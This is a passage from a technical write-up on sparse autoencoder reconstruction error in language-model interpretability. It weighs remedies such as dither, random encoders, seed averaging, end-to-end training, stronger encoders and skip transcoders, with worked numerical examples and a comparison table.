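The damage depends on precision and network type. At eight bits, bias correction made no useful difference to Urban's network (81.38 percent against 81.45). *Fighting Quantization Bias With Bias* (2019) attributes the shift to rounding errors that happen not to cancel out, which is unlikely in layers with many parameters but can dominate in layers with few. Large language models have very wide layers, which may be why this problem is less visible in them.

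Bias correction removes only the average of the output error over all inputs. The remaining error, (W − Ŵ)(x − E[x]), is still a linear function of the input and may still be correlated with the correct output. GPTQ's compensation reduces this error too, but what remains is still fixed for each input. The claim that weight bias is harmless therefore holds approximately for the perplexity of large models at moderate precision, and perplexity can hide damage to individual latents.

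### What could play the part of dither in an SAE

Subtractive dither works because a quantizer's grid repeats, so moving the input by one step moves the output equally and leaves the error unchanged. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no fixed shift with this property.

One could still apply the same method by adding noise v to the activation, running the SAE and subtracting v from the reconstruction. The error would then be (x + v) − SAE(x + v), which is the SAE's error on the noisy activation. But an SAE uses only a few latents at a time, so it can reproduce very little dense random noise. If the noise is small, SAE(x + v) is close to SAE(x), so the new error is roughly the old error plus v. The noise makes the reconstruction worse, and the error still depends on the signal.

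Noise could smooth the jumps at a selection threshold. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 1 and a value of 0.99, so it normally returns 0. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 is added to the value, the latent is active on 46 percent of draws and its average output is about 0.5. A small change in the activation no longer switches the average output between 0 and 1, but that average is about half the correct value.

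Stochastic rounding of the coefficients would remove that bias. More generally, an encoder could keep each coefficient with probability p and divide the ones it keeps by p. If the full set of coefficients reconstructs the activation exactly, the reconstruction from the kept coefficients is unbiased conditional on the activation.

Random encoding can greatly increase the variance of the reconstruction. Suppose an activation has a squared length of 1, with 0.8 carried by 60 latents and 0.2 spread evenly over 700 perpendicular directions. A normal SAE drops those 700 directions and has a squared error of 0.2. A random encoder could keep about 60 of them and multiply each by 700/60. Its reconstruction would be correct on average, but its expected squared error would be 2.1, about ten times the normal SAE's error and twice the activation's squared length. Averaging over many draws would reduce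 the error, but the average would use all 760 directions and so would no longer be a sparse explanation.

This scheme also cannot recover a feature whose coefficient the encoder never estimates. Variational autoencoders sample their latents at random, but their training does not require the average reconstruction to equal the input. No one appears to have published an SAE with a random encoder designed to make its error conditionally unbiased.

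### Averaging over several SAEs

Averaging the reconstructions of several SAEs trained from different random seeds can only partly substitute for averaging over repeated draws of dither. It reduces the error that differs between seeds but leaves the error they share, which probably includes rare features that all the SAEs miss and dense activity that none of them can represent.

Averaging SAEs also doesn't reduce the covariance between error and signal. For an SAE whose decoder minimizes squared error, Cov(e, x) = Var(e). The covariance of an average is the average of the covariances, so averaging ten SAEs with the same error variance lowers Var(e) but leaves Cov(e, x) unchanged.

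Suppose the activations have a variance of 1, each SAE's error has a variance of 0.2, and the errors of any two SAEs have a correlation of 0.7. Averaging ten SAEs lowers the error variance to 0.146. But the error's correlation with the signal rises from 0.45 to 0.52, because averaging removes only error that was unrelated to the signal. Multiplying the averaged reconstruction by 1.07 minimizes the squared error, and both the squared error and the covariance between the error and the signal are then 0.142.

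Ten SAEs with 60 active latents each use up to 600 latents per token, so they should be compared with a single SAE trained to use 600, rather than one of the original size. That larger SAE would probably reconstruct the activation better than the ten together.

Averaging across seeds would not correct the circuit example with two correlated features either, because the best decoder direction for the single latent is d₁ + 0.6·d₂, and every seed that reaches the optimum learns this direction. Comparing seeds is still a useful check, since a connection that appears in only one SAE's graph may come from that SAE's training rather than from the model. But a connection can appear in every seed's graph without being causal.

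### Changing the training target or the encoder

End-to-end training inserts x̂ into the model and trains the SAE to minimize the difference between the resulting predictions and the original ones, usually measured by KL divergence, rather than the difference between x̂ and x. Errors in directions that barely affect the predictions add little to this loss, so the SAE can use its latents for directions that affect them more. This training takes more compute because it has to calculate gradients through all the later layers.

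End-to-end training does not necessarily give better causal estimates. In the two-feature example, the best prediction of the output from the only latent is still 1.6·f₁, so end-to-end training on the output's squared error would give the latent the same inflated share as ordinary training does. The reconstruction may also lead the later layers to the right prediction through a different computation.

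In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues kept the decoder directions of Gemma Scope SAEs but replaced the encoder with a stronger one, gradient pursuit, which runs a greedy search separately on each activation. It used as many latents per activation as the original encoder. FVU fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear error stayed almost the same. They suggest that the search mainly corrected simple linear errors such as shrinkage.

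That result is some evidence against their suspicion that the nonlinear error consists largely of mistakes on features the SAE already represents, because a better encoder should have corrected many of those mistakes. The test is not decisive, since a greedy search can miss the best combination of latents.

Even a perfect search would leave the error correlated with the signal. Once the search has chosen the latents and the best coefficients for them, the error is perpendicular to all their directions and therefore, ignoring the decoder's constant offset, to the reconstruction. So e·x = ‖e‖² for each activation, and any remaining error points partly along the signal. The search also makes circuit analysis harder, because the edges into a latent can no longer be calculated from a fixed encoder direction.

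### Giving the error a source

Circuit graphs usually treat error nodes as fixed inputs. Engels and colleagues tested whether earlier parts of the model could explain these errors. The residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B is the sum of the stream after layer 19 and the outputs of one attention layer and one MLP layer. They fitted linear regressions to predict the layer 20 SAE's error from SAE reconstructions of these earlier activations.

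The regression explained 6 to 10 percent of the total error and 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error, depending on which earlier component it used. A researcher could use such a regression to draw edges into part of an error node in a graph. That part would then respond to changes in earlier latents, but at least 90 percent of the total error would still have no source in the graph.

The layer 20 reconstruction predicted 50 percent of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues caution that this figure may be misleading, because they calculate the nonlinear error by subtracting that reconstruction from the activation.

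Another option is to let part of the signal bypass the latents. Engels and colleagues propose adding a "low-rank dense side channel" to SAEs, a linear path that can carry a limited number of directions. The limit is essential because an unrestricted path could copy the activation, leaving nothing for the latents to encode.

Transcoders can use an unrestricted path because they predict an MLP layer's output from its input. A skip transcoder adds a linear map from input to output alongside its latents:

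ŷ = W_dec f(x) + W_skip x + b.

If training finds the least-squares optimum for W_skip, the error y − ŷ is uncorrelated with the input x, so no linear function of x can predict it. The error is still correlated with the true output y, by the same identity as before.

A bypass can fix the two-feature example. If a side channel carries f₂·d₂, the latent no longer has to account for the missing feature. Its best decoder direction becomes d₁, and the graph assigns f₁ and f₂ their correct shares. The improvement depends on the channel carrying the right direction. The explanation is also only partial, because the bypass mixes many unlabeled features. But unlike a frozen error node, the bypass responds to changes in earlier layers.

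### Comparing the remedies

The table sets out what each remedy guarantees under ideal conditions and what it costs.

| Remedy | Effect on the error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Subtractive lattice dither with rescaling | Conditionally unbiased | Regenerating the noise at every read |
| Frozen random rotation | Spreads large entries and evens out the error, with no guarantee for each vector | An extra transform |
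| QJL with a fresh random matrix | Conditionally unbiased | Mean squared error of 1.57 at one bit, against 0.36 at best |
| EDEN with unbiased scaling | Perpendicular to each vector, and conditionally unbiased with a fresh rotation | Mean squared error of 0.57 at one bit |
| Stochastic rounding | Conditionally unbiased | Twice the average variance of plain rounding with fine steps |
| Weight bias correction | Averages to zero over all inputs | Estimating each layer's average input |
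| Averaging SAEs | Smaller, with the same covariance with the signal | Training and running several SAEs |
| End-to-end SAE training | Less harmful to the predictions | Gradients through the later layers |
| Stronger SAE encoder | Smaller, and nearly uncorrelated with the reconstruction | A search for every activation |
| Skip transcoder | Uncorrelated with the layer's input | A dense path without labels |

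The evidence for these remedies comes mainly from reconstruction error, perplexity and task accuracy. Neither Domb and colleagues nor Zandieh and colleagues examined latents or circuits in the models they compressed. Engels and colleagues predicted SAE error from earlier layers with circuit analysis in mind, but they measured explained variance rather than the accuracy of a circuit graph.

Running Li's intervention experiment with and without each remedy would test the remedies directly. A linear bypass should help because it responds to the intervention, whereas averaging SAEs with frozen error nodes should help much less. No one appears to have published such a comparison for any remedy in the table.
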